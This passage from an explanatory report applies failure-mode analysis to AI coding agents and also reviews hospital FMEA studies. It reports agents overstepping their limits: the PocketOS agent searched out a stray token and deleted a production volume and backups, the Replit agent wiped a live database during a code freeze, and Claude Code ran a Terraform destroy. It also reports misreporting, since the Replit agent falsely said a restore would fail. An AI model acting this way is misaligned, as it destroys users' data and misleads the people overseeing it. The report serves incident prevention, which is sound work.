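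The missing delay was harder to spot. A customer who lost a volume on 13 April learned from a Railway employee that the 48-hour window in the volume documentation applied only to the dashboard (*Postgress volume lost* (2026)). Anyone who had read only that page could reasonably have expected the delay to apply everywhere.

Tests could easily have missed the agent's search for a token. If such searches were as frequent as the behavior in the continuation audits described earlier (1% to 6% of sessions), a trial of 20 sessions would have a 29% to 82% chance of missing them. Searching the disk for keys takes less work and doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do.

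PocketOS had written rules. The agent later quoted one that banned destructive "git commands", which change the history of a project's code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so an FMEA line for this rule could have exposed a gap in its wording as well as the lack of enforcement.

### The advantage of hindsight

The table makes the methods look better than they are, because anyone compiling it already knows which seven faults to look for. A worksheet written in March might have had a hundred lines, most of them about failures that never happened. The team could also have listed the deletion and then ignored it. If they had never seen one, they might have scored its occurrence as 1, which the Action Priority table rates as Low even at the highest severity. The override suggested earlier for irreversible effects would have kept the deletion as an open item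 on the worksheet.

Relying on evidence from before the incident partly guards against hindsight. The sentence about backups and the other customer's question both predate the incident, so it seems an analyst could have found the backup problem. The evidence is weaker that an analyst could have foreseen the agent's search for a token. A fairer trial would give analysts the documents for several systems, some of which later failed, without telling them which. It would then count how many of the real failures they listed and how many other failures they ranked higher.

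Knowing the outcome also distorts severity ratings. On 25 April, PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of data. Two days later, the same design seemed to have caused a few days of disruption. An analyst who scored the case by its final outcome would give the design credit for off-site copies that the customer didn't know about.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its "confession" was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this after the deletion, so the explanation may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a record of what led to the action. The agent's log from before the deletion would be better evidence.

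### Two similar deletions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database during the change freeze mentioned earlier. Fortune reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version would not work, but it did. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

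In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the systems behind an online course platform. Nolan (2026) reported the case the following month in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, and the platform's engineer, Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of what it manages. He had left the list on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of the existing systems. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and meanwhile copied over the old list. The agent loaded the list and used Terraform to destroy everything on it, including the live database with two and a half years of students' work. This also deleted the automatic backups, but Amazon found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

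Searching for stray credentials would have helped only PocketOS. Grigorev had given the agent its access, and he let the command run because the agent's explanation sounded logical. He had also rejected the agent's advice to keep the new project separate from the course platform, because combining them would save $5 to $10 a month.

A more widely useful question is what a single command could delete and whether the backups would survive. In all three cases, the customer at first believed the data was gone but later got it back. Grigorev now uses software to restore a backup and query it every night, and he runs destructive commands himself.

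### Do two teams find the same failures?

Whether an analysis catches a failure also depends on who does it. In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber recruited two teams, 14 people in all, from two large teaching hospitals in the same English health service trust. Each team separately applied FMEA to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

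| Result | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of all risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | Not applicable |

The teams also disagreed on the five most important failures.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failure modes both teams missed. Team 2 found 17 of Team 1's 50, or about a third. If Team 2's 50 were also about a third of all the failure modes, the total would be about 147 (50 × 50 ÷ 17), of which the two teams together found 83. This estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure mode was equally easy to find. Some are more obvious than others, so the true total is probably higher.

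Shebl, Franklin and Barber then compared the teams' lists with three years of incident reports (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents (59%). Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. With so few incidents, the true share of foreseen failures could be anywhere from about 36% to 79%.

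The teams' scores matched the incident reports poorly. The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams gave most failures a severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, but the reports recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams imagined the worst effects, whereas the staff had seen what happened.

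That doesn't prove the teams' scores were wrong, because the teams may have known about failures that nobody reported. Shebl and colleagues cite research in which hospital reporting systems caught only about 6% of the adverse events found by reviewing patients' records.

The teams did better at describing the work. A researcher who shadowed hospital pharmacists for two weeks recorded the same main steps the teams had mapped. Shebl and colleagues consider FMEA useful for understanding a process but advise hospitals not to rely on it alone. They suggest audits and incident reports to help find failures, and see no need to give each failure numerical scores.

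Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: an empirical analysis of failure mode scoring procedures*, found that scores varied considerably between team members and that different ways of combining them changed the ranking. They favour agreeing on scores through discussion, because members then have to explain their reasons.

A second team might be worth the cost for the retailer. Westgard cites an average of 96 staff hours for an FMEA in healthcare, or $2,400 at the illustrative $25 an hour used earlier. The second team should work without seeing the first team's list. The retailer should keep the failures that only one team found and avoid averaging the two teams' scores, since that would hide where they disagreed.

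### Does the analysis reduce incidents?

Finding more possible failures is useful only if fewer failures then happen. The comparisons of FMEA and STPA described earlier mostly measure what each method finds and how long it takes, so they can't establish whether using either method leads to fewer failures.

Some hospital studies have looked at incidents directly. Li, He and Wang (2017), in *Application of failure mode and effect analysis*, linked an FMEA at a Chinese hospital to fewer catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care. A team of 15 identified 25 failure modes and acted first on those with a risk priority number of 100 or more.

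Comparing a hospital before and after an FMEA can exaggerate the benefit, because hospitals may start one when things are going badly, and unusually high numbers of problems often fall anyway. A cancer centre in Jordan, for example, used the method after problems with blood samples had increased and kept recurring (*Using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in Improving Nursing Blood Sampling*). Other studies don't report results at all. One of these, included in a review of hospital wards, had carried out every step of the method (*Evaluating the application of failure mode and effects analysis technique*).

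Fixing a known hazard probably prevents some incidents, but this evidence doesn't show how many an FMEA would prevent for a retailer's agent.

### Analyses written by AI

An AI model can produce a hazard analysis much faster than a hospital team, but the results vary between models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* gave five models the same three systems to analyse: automatic emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. The average number of unsafe commands identified per system ranged from 45 for GPT-4o to 183 for Claude Sonnet 4. Repeated runs of the same model usually varied by 12% or less.

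A longer list isn't necessarily better. When the tool analysed itself, it listed 48 unsafe commands from a 227-word description and 80 from a 490-word description of the same components. When a shorter description left out the component that compares different models' answers, the tool listed no hazards involving it. An AI analyst would probably also have missed PocketOS's stray token unless someone had included it in the description.

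Models can also cite safety standards that don't exist or write requirements too vague to test. The paper proposes several checks in ordinary software:

- It creates a space for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe command, so the model can't skip one unnoticed.
- It compares cited standards with a reference list and flags vague words such as "adequate".
- It compares several models' findings by meaning. An earlier version compared only their labels, and reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same part.
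- It blocks the PDF and e-mail versions of a report that contains errors, unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

Written rules for the task also helped, raising the share of fully safe answers from 10% to 80% on 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference.

These checks mostly concern the form of the analysis. In one set of runs, eight answers broke off partway and the software recorded them as "not applicable", which a hurried reader could take to mean there was no hazard. No practising safety engineers have scored the tool's analyses, so the number of real hazards it misses is unknown. After its own team has written a first list, the retailer could use such a tool to suggest extra lines for its worksheet.

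### What incident databases leave out

Incident databases can reveal failures that neither a team nor a model identified. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) covers the PocketOS case, which would give the retailer a good reason to ask what the agent could do with a credential it found by accident.

The details need checking because a database may keep early reports after the facts have changed. One article stored with that entry, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although April 25 was a Saturday. It also omits the recovery, which the database's own summary mentions. In November 2026, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still reported "significant data loss". It also listed the car rental software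 company under real estate and described a 30-hour outage, although 30 hours was how long Crane had waited for an answer about recovery.

Databases that rely on press coverage will also miss less publicized cases. Crane posted publicly and asked reporters to get in touch, while the customer who lost a volume on 13 April wrote to a support forum. Near misses are even easier to overlook. In May, a customer thought Railway's own agent had wiped a live database, but the agent had only prepared the change for review and nobody had applied it (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). That case is useful to an analyst because it shows a safeguard working.

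Companies may also dispute whether AI caused an incident. Nolan reports that an internal Amazon document about a series of outages originally cited AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

An incident database can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it unfolded. It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how many agents ran without an incident. If a database listed ten deletions by coding agents and two wrong refunds, that wouldn't show that deletions were five times as common, because people are much more likely to notice a deleted database than a small overpayment.
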